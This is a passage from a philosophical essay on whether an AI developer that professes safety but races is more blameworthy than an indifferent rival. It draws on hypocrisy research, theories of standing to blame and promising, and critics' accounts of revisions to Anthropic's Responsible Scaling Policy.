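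### Credit that a developer has not earned

*From inconsistency to hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) discusses a study by James Westphal and Edward Zajac in which shareholders rewarded companies for saying they would reform their governance, whether or not the companies did. People known for caring about a value can also get the benefit of the doubt when they appear to violate it, unless observers decide they are hypocrites. So if both developers get the same worrying test result and release the model anyway, people may assume that the one that professes safety had a good reason.

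The credit can later become a liability. Effron and colleagues cite another study, of companies that had backdated stock options. Share prices fell further if a company's earlier social responsibility programmes had been about corporate governance than if they had been about something else.

Since our two developers act identically, the one that professes safety doesn't deserve any extra money or talent it attracts because people think it takes more care. It might still deserve credit for other things. Public warnings that lead a government to prepare for an accident are useful, even if the developer's release was reckless. Its critics need to show that it has taken credit for care it didn't take, which is harder than showing that it has a good reputation.

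Some psychologists think undeserved credit is central to hypocrisy, and that hypocrisy need not involve deceiving anyone else. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020), in *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, tested this in seven experiments with 3,468 participants, who judged people who looked worse in public than they were in private. In one experiment, 156 students judged an executive whose firm helped either tobacco companies or casinos make more money, and who secretly gave time and money to treating addiction. They found him more hypocritical when he fought the addiction his own firm promoted (3.64 on a seven-point scale) than when he fought the other one (3.08). They also praised him less when the addiction was one his firm promoted.

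False signalling can't easily explain this, because he kept his good deeds secret. O'Connor and colleagues argue that he seemed to be clearing his conscience without doing enough to deserve it. In a later experiment, secret good deeds seemed hypocritical when they relieved guilt. By this standard, a developer's leaders could be hypocrites if paying for safety research made them feel entitled to race, even if they told no one about it.

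But people can find someone more hypocritical and still think better of him. Another of the experiments was about Noel Biderman, who ran a website for people seeking extramarital affairs. Participants who learned that he had been faithful to his wife thought him more hypocritical than participants who didn't know this (5.23 against 4.62), but they also thought better of him overall (3.10 against 2.52). Similarly, a developer that races and does valuable safety research may seem more hypocritical than one that only races, and still be better.

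### Whom people condemn and who deserves it

It would be tempting to settle the comparison between the two developers by asking people which one they condemn more. Even as a matter of psychology, though, the answer depends on what the other wrongdoer says. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) compared hypocrites with people who were frank about their low standards, in *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*. In one experiment, 564 people read an interview with a fictional politician. In one version he said that it is never okay for a politician to lie, in another he said that it sometimes is, and in a third the subject didn't come up. Participants rated him, learned that he had lied about where his campaign money came from, and rated him again. These are their average ratings, from 1 to 7:

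| What he had said about lying | Morality before the lie came out | Morality afterwards | Hypocrisy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never okay | 4.92 | 2.79 | 5.66 |
| Nothing | 4.65 | 2.94 | 5.24 |
| Sometimes okay | 2.54 | 1.96 | 4.97 |

The politician who had condemned lying lost the most ground, but he ended up about level with the one who had said nothing (the remaining gap was not statistically significant). The one who had admitted to flexible views on lying did worst throughout. In a pilot survey of 130 people in Chicago parks, only 8 percent thought that lying is never okay, so participants were probably not just applying their own strict standards. American local officials seem to be aware of this pattern. Huppert writes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they expected constituents to trust them more if they condemned lying and then lied than if they admitted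 to flexible views and told the same lie.

The indifferent developer, which tells anyone who asks that it doesn't care, resembles the frank politician more than the silent one. If people judge companies the same way, they might well condemn it more than the professing developer. They might condemn the professing developer more than a third company that takes the same risks and says nothing, as in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, or they might condemn the two about equally, as in this experiment. Huppert and colleagues suggest that people may expect everyone to be against lying, so even a silent liar seems a bit hypocritical. Jordan and Sommers (2022) later concluded in a review, *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, that people do not always judge hypocrites more harshly than ordinary wrongdoers.

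People gave the frank politician lower ratings mainly because they expected him to lie again. In a similar experiment with 1,021 participants, this expectation affected the moral ratings more than four times as much as hypocrisy did. Voters have reason to consider future lies, but those lies don't affect how much blame someone deserves for a lie already told. Likewise, someone who condemns the indifferent developer because it will probably do something worse next year isn't judging this year's release.

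People are also more likely to accuse their enemies of hypocrisy and to defend their allies, according to London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy?* (2024). *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people often make the charge because it helps them dismiss a message they find threatening. A warning that AI could kill everyone is very threatening, so some people may call the developer that gives it a hypocrite mostly to avoid thinking about whether the warning is right.

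People who seem competent also get less benefit of the doubt. Dong and colleagues (2021) found that people judged competent hypocrites more harshly because the mismatch between their words and actions looked more deliberate and more self-interested. This may be unfair to an AI developer whose departments simply failed to coordinate. Outsiders may assume that engineers who can build a frontier model can also keep to a testing schedule, and that a missed test was therefore intentional.

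The experiments are still useful to a moral philosopher. If Jordan and colleagues are right that much of the anger at hypocrites comes from feeling duped, then anyone who feels sure the developer professing safety is worse can imagine a case where that developer fools nobody and check whether they still feel sure. If they don't, their intuition was about deception.

### Trust and mere reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. She used the example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept one day, they might have been annoyed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. To trust people, for Baier, is to rely on their good will towards you, which leaves you open to harm if they don't have it. You can rely on someone's habits, or on their fear of the police, without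 trusting them.

People can rely on the indifferent developer in this thinner sense. They may expect it to avoid the worst accidents because it fears lawsuits or losing customers. If it miscalculates and people die, it has wronged them terribly, but they can't say they thought it cared about them, because it told them it didn't. The professing developer asked people to count on its concern for them, so it can betray them as well as endanger them. It can do this even if it was sincere, just as a friend who meant to keep your secret still lets you down by blurting it out.

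This favours the indifferent developer only up to a point. Baier also pointed out that we trust strangers constantly and rarely notice it. Someone who has never heard the indifferent developer's announcement may trust it not to kill them, as they would trust any company, and the developer can let that person down. Even for people who have heard it, the announcement is a poor defence. A restaurant that posts a sign saying its cooks don't wash their hands doesn't betray customers who read the sign, but the food is just as likely to make them ill.

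A developer that professes safety betrays only those who trusted it with something in particular, had reasonable grounds for doing so, and then found that it failed in that respect. Whether it also made them a promise is a separate question.

The developer's staff probably have the strongest claim to have been betrayed. Suppose an engineer turns down a better-paid job because the developer tells her that she will have time to test its models properly. If it knew that she wouldn't, it got several years of her work by deceiving her, even if no accident ever happens. Her complaint is less clear if the developer meant what it said and then gave in to competition, and a senior manager who helped to shorten the tests has no such complaint. An employee who finds out and stays for the salary may have been betrayed at first, but can't claim that she is still being deceived.

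Investors vary more. One fund might buy shares because it believes the developer will put safety ahead of profit. Another might buy them because it thinks talk about safety attracts customers, while hoping the company doesn't take safety too seriously. If the developer cuts its tests short, only the first fund can complain of broken trust. The second may lose money when the story comes out, but it was relying on the company's marketing. Whether either fund could win in court is a separate question.

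Customers have a complaint if they were relying on what the developer failed to provide. A hospital that chose the model because of the promised eight weeks of testing got less than it had reason to expect. A student who uses the model to summarise novels probably never thought about the testing. Trust in a product is also narrower than trust in a company. If a developer takes great care that its chatbot gives accurate medical advice but takes reckless risks with its most powerful systems, the hospital may still have got what it trusted the developer to provide.

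Legislators are in a more unusual position because they trust developers on other people's behalf. Suppose a senator abandons a bill requiring outside tests after the developer assures her that its own tests are thorough. She ought to have been more sceptical, since checking such claims is part of her job, but her carelessness doesn't excuse the developer if it misled her. Bloomfield argues that a particular problem with hypocrites is that their testimony isn't trustworthy. This is a serious problem when a developer's own test results may be the main evidence legislators have.

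Most of the people a dangerous release puts at risk belong to none of these groups. A farmer who has never heard of either developer has the same complaint against both. For him, the professing developer's deception is like the drunk driver's tax fraud, a real wrong done to somebody else. The exception is deception that helps cause the danger. If the senator's bill would have stopped the release, then misleading her was part of how the developer endangered the farmer, and he can reasonably hold it against the developer even though nobody lied to him.

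### Does admitting the danger help?

Some developers, including Anthropic, openly warn that the technology they are building is dangerous. Perhaps such a developer is at worst an honest hypocrite, and no more to blame than a rival that takes the same risks in silence. Someone who reads the warning and invests anyway can hardly complain that they thought the work was harmless. Schaefer and Jeffers would add that people who disclose at the outset that their conduct doesn't match their words don't make moral talk less reliable, so there is no need to punish them for the mismatch.

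The reply is that admitting a technology is dangerous is different from admitting to being less careful than one claims. A surgeon who warns her patients that heart operations are risky hasn't told them that she skips the safety checklist. If anything, the warning makes them trust her more by making her sound conscientious. Participants in the fifth study by Jordan and colleagues didn't forgive hypocrites who confessed to a different fault, and a general warning about AI may likewise not excuse a developer, because it doesn't admit the relevant one. The warning also has to reach the people who heard the safety claims, and a paragraph in a prospectus doesn't correct what a recruiter told a new engineer.

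A developer might admit, more specifically, that it thinks eight weeks of testing are necessary, that it did three, and that it released the model anyway. It would then not be deceiving anyone about this release, but it would be no less to blame for the risk. Participants in the experiments judged honest hypocrites as favorably as silent wrongdoers, but the silent wrongdoers had still done something wrong.

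More often, a developer admits to racing but defends it on the grounds that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. The developer doesn't accept that it is at fault, so this isn't a confession. It is more like the politician who says that lying is sometimes okay. People may dislike hearing the argument, and it may be a bad one, but a developer that believes it and states it openly isn't deceiving anybody.

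The defence works against some accusations but not others. Anthropic openly builds advanced AI, so it is hard to say whom it deceives by warning about the technology while racing to build it. But a general warning about AI would not answer the MisAnthropic Statement's complaint about quietly weakened pledges, if that complaint is accurate, because it wouldn't tell anyone that the pledges had changed.

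## Who may blame whom

A developer that deceives nobody can still be accused of hypocrisy if it criticises its rivals. Suppose the professing developer tests a model for three weeks instead of eight, then condemns a rival for testing too little. The criticism is accurate, but many philosophers think the professing developer isn't entitled to make it. They accept a *nonhypocrisy condition*, under which a person has the standing to blame someone else for breaking a norm only if the blame isn't hypocritical.

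Fritz and Miller illustrate the condition in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame* with Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the law school admission test. When Jeff reproaches Kate for cheating, she asks who he is to blame her. Tognazzini points out in *On Losing One's Moral Voice* that such a reply makes sense even if everyone knows she cheated.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee standing. A stranger with a spotless record may have no business commenting on how Kate got into law school. A lack of standing also doesn't settle whether someone should speak. If Jeff is the only person who can talk Kate out of cheating again, perhaps he should do it anyway.

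### Why a hypocrite might lose the right to blame

R. Jay Wallace, who signed the MisAnthropic Statement, defends the condition by appealing to the equality of persons. Everyone has an interest in avoiding the disapproval that comes with blame, and people lose their protection from it when they do wrong. By blaming Kate, Jeff treats her as having lost that protection by cheating. He cheated too, but acts as if he still has it, so he gives his own interests more weight than hers. Wallace concludes that blaming people commits us to examining our own conduct.

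Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, objects that this explains only what is wrong with blaming people openly. If Jeff seethes in private, Kate suffers no disapproval, but he still seems to have no right to his indignation. Todd also thinks the commitment to self-examination is hard to specify. If it is only a general duty to reflect now and then, a hypocrite might fulfil it on some other occasion. If every act of blame requires self-examination, someone who gets angry at a friend for not turning up at the airport does wrong by not first examining his own record, even if he has never let anyone down.

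Fritz and Miller also start from equality, but their argument covers private blame. It has five premises:

1. A hypocrite about a norm is disposed, without good reason, to blame others but not himself for breaking it.
2. Anyone with that disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality with respect to that norm.
3. Rejecting the impartiality of morality means rejecting the equality of persons, because equality entails impartiality.
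4. The equality of persons is what gives each of us the right to blame others for breaking the norm.
5. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.

It follows that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame others for breaking the norm. Fritz and Miller support the fifth premise with the case of a son who disowns his family and comes back years later to demand his inheritance. He has rejected the relationship that would have entitled him to it. The comparison helps only if people can lose the right to blame in the same way. Someone who thinks victims may always complain would dispute that.

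Fritz and Miller's argument also applies to people who make exceptions for others. Olivia blames herself and everyone else for lying, but never Paige, whom she adores. Fritz and Miller accept that Olivia has no standing to blame anyone for lying. Todd finds this implausible. He imagines the terrorists who attacked Paris telling Westerners that they have no right to condemn the attack because they hardly noticed a similar one in Turkey. The accusation of bias may be fair, and Westerners may have reason to be ashamed, but surely they can still condemn the murders in Paris. Todd says such people have the right to blame but use it unfairly.

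On Todd's own view, standing to blame depends on commitment to the value the act violates. The blamer must endorse it as a genuine value and be at least somewhat motivated to act on it. Past wrongdoing matters only as evidence that this commitment is missing. For example, three shopkeepers are furious at a shoplifter. Simon steals from other shops himself. Sebastian has often set out to do so, but each time his car broke down or the shop was closed. Samuel would like to steal but has no car. Todd thinks all three lack standing, since only luck separates them. The view fits these cases well, but Todd admits to having no deeper explanation of why people without the commitment lack standing, and it may just be a basic moral fact that they do.

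### People who blame only themselves

People who blame themselves more harshly than others pose a problem for the argument from equality. Adrian blames himself severely for stealing $10 from someone rich, but only mildly disapproves when Beth steals everything a poor person owns. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls this *hypercrisy*, the reverse of hypocrisy. Adrian treats himself and Beth unequally for no good reason, so if denying equality removes standing, he should have no standing to blame her. But Beth can hardly dismiss his disapproval because he is even harder on himself. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that something else must explain why hypocrites lose standing, and suggests that they lose it because they aren't serious about the norm.

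Tierney replies in *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame* that this suggestion faces the same problem. Adrian may blame himself out of self-loathing, without caring much about theft. He then isn't serious about the norm either, but Beth still can't dismiss what he says. Todd's view looks vulnerable to this too, since being serious about a norm is close to being committed to a value. Todd could answer that if Adrian doesn't care about theft at all, he really has no standing to blame Beth. That answer seems tolerable to me only if Adrian's disapproval of Beth is as hollow as his self-reproach.

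Tierney adds that a person can have standing to blame others without having standing to blame himself, and vice versa. Adrian's friends might fairly ask him whether he would treat anyone else so harshly. A hypocrite, by contrast, can't properly blame others but can blame himself, and people often urge him to. Similarly, a developer that has lost the right to condemn its rivals' short tests can still condemn its own, and may regain that right by doing so sincerely.

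### Blame that is hypocritical and still useful

In *Epistemically Hypocritical Blame*, Cunningham (2024) counts Macalester Bell among a minority of philosophers who doubt that standing matters. Bell points out that people can learn from a hypocrite's criticism as well as from a saint's. Bell also argues that nobody thinks people lose their standing when they blame others in petty or arrogant ways, so hypocrisy shouldn't take it away either. Fritz and Miller answer that an arrogant person needn't exempt himself from the rule he applies to others, and that Bell confuses the value of blaming with the right to do it. A trespasser who waters your dying plants does something useful but still has no right to be in your garden.

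In *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, Upadhyaya (2023) argues that hypocritical blame can do some good and still be wrong. In one example, Amy has shouted a racist insult. Blake, who has publicly abused someone over caste, tells her to apologise but refuses to discuss what he did. This is probably better than saying nothing, since Amy may listen. Upadhyaya thinks it is still wrong, because Blake could have done something better that was only a little harder. He could have talked with Amy about both insults and how each of them should make amends, drawing on his own experience of doing much the same thing.

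The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a case with the same structure. Someone enters a burning building and could carry out a baby and a parrot, but takes only the parrot because carrying both would be awkward. Saving the parrot is better than staying safely outside, but leaving the baby is wrong. Upadhyaya accepts that the consequences of admitting a fault, such as prison, can sometimes excuse silence about it.

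By this standard, the professing developer should publish its own shortened testing schedule alongside its criticism of rivals, rather than simply stop criticising them. It should also discuss how both companies could test for longer. It may know better than any outsider how a launch date shortens testing. Fear of lawsuits might make it reluctant, but embarrassment in front of a rival that did the same thing is a poor excuse.

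### Critics who would have done the same

A chief executive might tell critics that they would race too if they ran the company. On Todd's view, this could undermine the critics' standing to blame if it were true and reflected what they actually care about. Isserow (2022) disagrees in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, using a case from Thomas Nagel. A German moves to Argentina for business in 1930 and lives a harmless life, but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany. Isserow thinks he can still blame the people who became officers. Stanley Milgram's experiments suggest that many ordinary people would give someone painful electric shocks if an authority told them to. If a hidden weakness like this were enough to remove standing, hardly anybody could blame the Nazis.

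Isserow holds that people lose standing to blame through a lack of commitment only once they have shown that lack, though an intention they never act on can be enough to show it. For example, Molly and Naomi each decide to humiliate an unpopular classmate if he asks them to the prom. He asks Molly, and she humiliates him. Naomi lacks standing to blame her, because Naomi had made the same decision. If Naomi had never considered it and had never shown such cruelty before, she would have standing to blame Molly, even if she would have done the same in Molly's place.

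A professor who has never run an AI company may criticise one that races, even if she might have given in to the same pressure. But a founder who planned to race and ran out of money may not criticise it unless he has since changed his mind. The executive's reply may still be a partial excuse. If nearly anyone would have given in, resisting was probably hard, and that can reduce the blame a company deserves, no matter who blames it.

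### From lost standing to added guilt

Jeff's hypocrisy doesn't make Kate any less guilty. It also doesn't make Jeff any guiltier of cheating on the test, because he had already cheated when he reproached her. The reproach may be unfair to Kate, which would be a further wrong.

Likewise, a developer that professes safety and condemns its rivals for racing while racing itself is a hypocrite, and it has no right to lecture them. It does not follow that the developer is more to blame for racing than a company that races and condemns nobody. The two charges are easy to confuse because "who are they to talk?" can sound like a verdict on the racing itself. But only the rivals can complain of hypocritical blame, since the people whom the race endangers lose nothing when one company unfairly scolds another.

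None of the defences of the nonhypocrisy condition shows that hypocrites are more culpable for their own failings. Wallace argues that hypocrites wrong the people they blame, and Fritz and Miller argue that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame. Todd's defence comes closest, because a company that doesn't care about safety may well be more to blame for a dangerous release. But the same would be true of an indifferent developer that had never professed to care about safety.

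The condition also does not apply to a developer that only warns. A company can say that AI could escape human control, and build AI itself, without blaming its rivals or anyone else. A critic who thinks it is wrong to do both needs other grounds for saying so.

### The standing of developers and their critics

How much standing to blame others the professing developer loses depends on how it treats its own failures. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who keeps lying out of weakness and feels awful about it. They say she can blame other liars because she judges herself by the same rule. A yielding developer that openly blames itself for its short tests could likewise criticise a rival for the same thing. On Fritz and Miller's view, it loses its standing if it excuses itself and condemns the rival. On Todd's view, it may keep some, provided it still cares about testing and that care has some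 influence on what it does.

Suppose a rival's reckless release damages the indifferent developer's computers. If the developer complains of recklessness, the rival can fairly reply that the developer is no better. On Todd's view, the developer never had standing to make this complaint, because it doesn't care about the value it is appealing to. A developer that doesn't care about safety therefore lacks standing whether or not it professes to care. Professing safety just makes the lack more noticeable, because companies that profess it are more likely to criticise others for neglecting it.

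Critics can also lack standing to blame, including the few signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement who have founded AI companies. G. A. Cohen distinguished two replies to a critic: "look who's talking" and "you're involved in it yourself". Someone might give the second reply to a critic who sold him the weapons he used. An AI developer could give it to an investor who paid for its computers, or to a commentator who encouraged it.

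Todd thinks a critic's involvement in a wrong matters only for what it reveals about the critic. He imagines two Nazi commanders, Steffen and Jonas, who each order a soldier to check a camp's fence and raise the alarm if prisoners are escaping. Steffen wants the prisoners caught. Jonas is secretly sabotaging the camp, and chooses the soldier he thinks most likely to let them go. In each case the soldier raises the alarm and the prisoners die. Jonas can blame the soldier for this and Steffen can't, although they gave the same order. Likewise, an investor who bought shares in a developer to press for longer tests, and did press for them, is better placed to complain about short tests than an investor who only wanted returns.

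People can also regain standing to blame. Todd's example is Paul, who abandoned his wife and baby at 25, later became a devoted father, and at 45 is indignant at a young man who has abandoned his own family. Todd thinks Paul may blame the young man, as long as Paul doesn't act as if he can't imagine the temptation. An engineer who once helped a developer shorten its tests can criticise the practice after changing her mind, though people may take a while to trust her judgment.

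A person can also have standing to blame a developer for breaking one norm but not another. An accelerationist who is building AI as fast as he can has no standing to blame Anthropic for its speed, but he can still blame it for misleading investors if he is honest with his own.

The statement also condemns Anthropic while saying that its rivals are in the same race. One statement about one company doesn't show whom its signatories would blame, but if some would blame only Anthropic for racing, and have no good reason to spare the others, they resemble Olivia. Fritz and Miller would say that these signatories have lost the right to blame anyone for racing, while Todd would say that they are using the right unfairly. The signatories might answer that Anthropic's safety branding justifies the difference, but that assumes branding makes racing worse, which is the point in dispute. They have a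 better answer if they have criticised other developers before and turned to Anthropic because it was about to sell shares.

A critic's standing has no bearing on whether Anthropic quietly weakened its pledges. A founder of a rival company may be the wrong person to complain that it did, but a mathematician with no stake in the industry could make the same complaint. If Anthropic replied only that some of its critics also build AI, it would not answer the complaint.

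### Hypocrisy charges in politics

O'Brien and Whelan (2022) argue in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that even if political hypocrisy is bad, calling it out is worse. An accusation of hypocrisy attacks a speaker's right to speak and ignores what the speaker said. When Scotland's chief medical officer told people to stay at home during the pandemic and then travelled to her second home, her trip revealed very little about whether the lockdown was a good policy. But people often treat the accusation as settling the argument. Some opponents of the campaign to remove Oxford's statue of Cecil Rhodes seemed to think it was enough to point out that a campaigner held a Rhodes scholarship.

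O'Brien and Whelan also object that the charge of hypocrisy groups together faults of very different seriousness. They add that democratic politics produces mismatches between words and conduct even among decent people, because politicians have to compromise and set goals they may not reach. Candour about one's own conduct would answer many of the charges, but it can be too much to ask. For example, a woman who campaigns to remove the stigma from abortion shouldn't have to reveal whether she has had one. O'Brien and Whelan recommend identifying and criticising the underlying fault instead.

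Their argument clearly applies to anyone who dismisses a warning about AI because it comes from a company building AI. The danger is just as great no matter who describes it, and the company may know more about it than most people.

O'Brien and Whelan's argument is less convincing when a developer is talking about itself. Outsiders can assess an argument for lockdowns without trusting the person who makes it. They usually can't check a company's claim that its internal tests are thorough, so they need to know whether it has lived up to its earlier statements. O'Brien and Whelan accept that hypocrisy can be a sign of unreliability, but doubt that it usually is. They cite Larry Craig, a US senator who supported anti-gay measures and solicited sex in a men's bathroom, which didn't obviously lead people to doubt his commitment to those measures. But anyone could look up how Craig voted, whereas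 few people can see what happens inside an AI company. Candour is also less of a burden for a company than for a person, because a company may have trade secrets and security to protect but has no personal matters, such as a medical history, to keep private.

Their advice to name the underlying fault still seems right. A legislator learns more from "It advertised eight weeks of testing and did three" than from "it is a hypocrite", and the developer can dispute the first charge by producing its records.

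## When a safety pledge is a promise

A developer that advertises eight weeks of testing and does three has at least given people false information. If the advertisement was a promise, the developer has also failed to give somebody what it owed them. A customer who never believed the advertisement can't complain of deception, but may still be able to complain of a broken promise. Nobody can make that complaint against the indifferent developer, which promised nothing, even if it also stopped testing after three weeks.

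### Promises and statements that resemble them

Suppose a hospital wants to know how long the professing developer will test its next model. "It will probably take eight weeks" is a prediction, and if testing takes three weeks, the chief executive who made it was merely wrong. "We intend to test for eight weeks" reports a plan, and people may change their plans, though they should usually warn anyone who is relying on them. "We aim for eight weeks" states only an aspiration. "Nobody tests like we do" is puffery, a boast that no sensible customer relies on. If the chief executive privately resolves to test for eight weeks but tells the hospital nothing, that is a vow, and breaking it lets down nobody else. "You have my word that we'll test for eight weeks" is a promise, so the hospital can insist on the eight weeks or release the developer from the promise.

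The word "commit" can express either a promise or just a firm intention. Someone can be committed to getting fit, for example, without owing it to anyone. Whether a pledge binds a developer depends on what makes any promise binding, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Assurance or authority

T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises bind because people have good reason to want assurance about what others will do. His Principle F, for fidelity, has six conditions. Applied to the hospital, they are:

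1. The developer voluntarily and intentionally leads the hospital to expect eight weeks of testing, unless the hospital agrees to less.
2. The developer knows that the hospital wants to be assured of this.
3. The developer acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
4. The hospital knows that the developer has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The developer intends the hospital to know this, and knows that it does.
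6. The hospital knows that the developer has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, the developer must test for eight weeks unless the hospital consents to less or the developer has some special justification. The last three conditions separate promises from hints. A salesman who leaves a testing schedule where the hospital's director will happen to see it may well mean to reassure her, but he hasn't promised her anything, because she doesn't know that he means to.

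Scanlon thinks people have weaker duties even when they haven't made a promise. They must take care not to raise expectations if others would lose by relying on them, and if they have raised such expectations, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning may be enough for that, but it isn't enough after a promise, because the hospital wanted eight weeks of testing and would still get only three.

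Joseph Raz, David Owens and Seana Shiffrin instead hold that someone who makes a promise gives the promisee authority over part of his conduct. Raz holds that to promise is to communicate an intention to take on an obligation by that very act of communicating. Owens argues that people have an interest in having a say over what others do, separate from their interest in knowing what others will do. Shiffrin describes promising as transferring a right to decide. Once the developer has promised, the hospital has the right to decide whether the developer may stop after three weeks.

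The two views differ over promises that nobody believes. Suppose a friend who has never repaid a loan asks you for $100 and promises to pay it back. You don't believe him, and he knows it, but you feel sorry for him and accept his terms. He surely owes you $100. The authority view explains this easily, since you accepted his promise. Principle F doesn't seem to apply, because he has no reason to think he has assured you of anything. Scanlon's defenders have to find another reason why the friend owes you the money, such as his having taken it on those terms.

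### Promising something to everyone

The views also differ on a pledge that a developer posts on its website for anyone to read. On Scanlon's view, such a pledge can bind the developer, but only towards some of the public. Someone who was worried about AI, read the pledge and felt reassured may have been promised something, since everybody knows what such pledges are for. Someone who dismissed the pledge or never heard of it was not promised anything.

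On the authority view, a pledge can be a promise even if the reader is sceptical. But the developer must have given authority to somebody, and "the public" can't accept a promise or release anyone from it. If each reader holds the authority separately, a single reader could hold the developer to a testing rule that everyone else considers obsolete. If the public holds it collectively, somebody has to speak for the public, perhaps a government. And if only the developer can change the pledge, it looks more like a vow made in front of witnesses. Thomas Hobbes pointed out that someone who is bound only to himself isn't bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes.

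A pledge made to a specific party avoids some of these problems. In July 2023 seven AI companies made commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. The government had asked for these commitments and publicly welcomed them, so it plainly accepted them. It could presumably also have released a company from them. If a developer assures an engineer that its testing pledge is serious, and she takes a job there because of that, it has promised her something too. The same is true of an investor who buys shares on that assurance. It is less natural to think of a developer's rivals as having been promised something. A developer might tell them "we'll hold back if you do", but a rival that doesn't hold back can't complain when the developer doesn't either.

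A pledge may protect people who cannot release the developer from it. If I promise your mother that I'll drive you to the airport and I don't turn up, you miss the flight, but only she could have released me from the promise. Philosophers disagree about whether I have wronged you as well as her. When a developer makes a safety pledge to the farmer's government, the farmer is in your position.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

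The best-known safety pledge by an AI developer is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has revised many times. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels that required stricter safeguards for more capable models, loosely modelled on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safeguards their capabilities required. It also said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and would define the fourth level before it first trained a model at the third.

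Much of the wording reads like a promise. Anthropic called the document a public commitment and expected its main near-term requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". But it described its internal forecasts of what models would be able to do as "not hard commitments". Exempting that one passage invites readers to think that the company meant the rest as commitments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's call for such policies, Anthropic said the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

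But Anthropic also kept the power to amend the policy. Its board could do so after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, as long as the company noted the changes in the document before implementing them. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it would almost certainly have to correct course. It expected most updates to be incremental, but could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

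Anthropic published a more flexible second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024 and said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). On the policy's history page, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It judged that none of these lapses made its models much less safe, and it extended the deadline to six months.

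By May 2025 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to prepare financially for a pause. The changelog omits this, though it records the end of the pledge to define each level in advance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also has a broader escape clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

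Anthropic made the biggest change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The company now separates what it will do itself from the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent stopgaps, or else withdraw or delete the model; pause training of models as capable | No general pledge to pause |
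| If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards, while admitting the danger and pressing for regulation | The most demanding safeguards are recommendations to the industry |
| If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a very capable model | No separate rule | No separate rule | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |

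Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance organization GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had. It mostly gave up commitments about the future. For instance, it no longer commits to protecting its most capable models against theft by state-backed hackers, and only recommends that the industry do so. In return, it promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it will publicly grade itself. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments". By April it had met two of them, one of which was to launch some ambitious security research projects.

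Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results didn't persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A fourth reason, given in the policy itself, is that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, a freedom every developer has, even one indifferent to safety.

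### What the critics say Anthropic broke

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, even if it was right to drop them. He says the earlier escape clause was for emergencies, whereas Anthropic now holds back only if every other relevant developer does. That slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic still commits to delaying if it is clearly ahead. But the new policy doesn't require it to delay when it is about level with its rivals, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest.

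Mowshowitz also collects evidence of how people at Anthropic used to describe the policy. When someone complained online that it didn't make clear when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause commitment. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy's lines were clear, not that they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

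Habryka looks like a promisee on either theory. He wanted and asked for assurance, and people who could be expected to know gave it to him. It is less clear that the company made these promises, since an employee talking at a party can't usually bind an employer. But if Anthropic knew that senior staff were describing the policy this way and let them continue, it can't easily disown what they said. Williams and Freund say that the company gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, says he never had the faintest belief in the policy. On Scanlon's view, he therefore has no complaint of a broken promise. On the authority view, he has one only if the company gave him some say in the matter.

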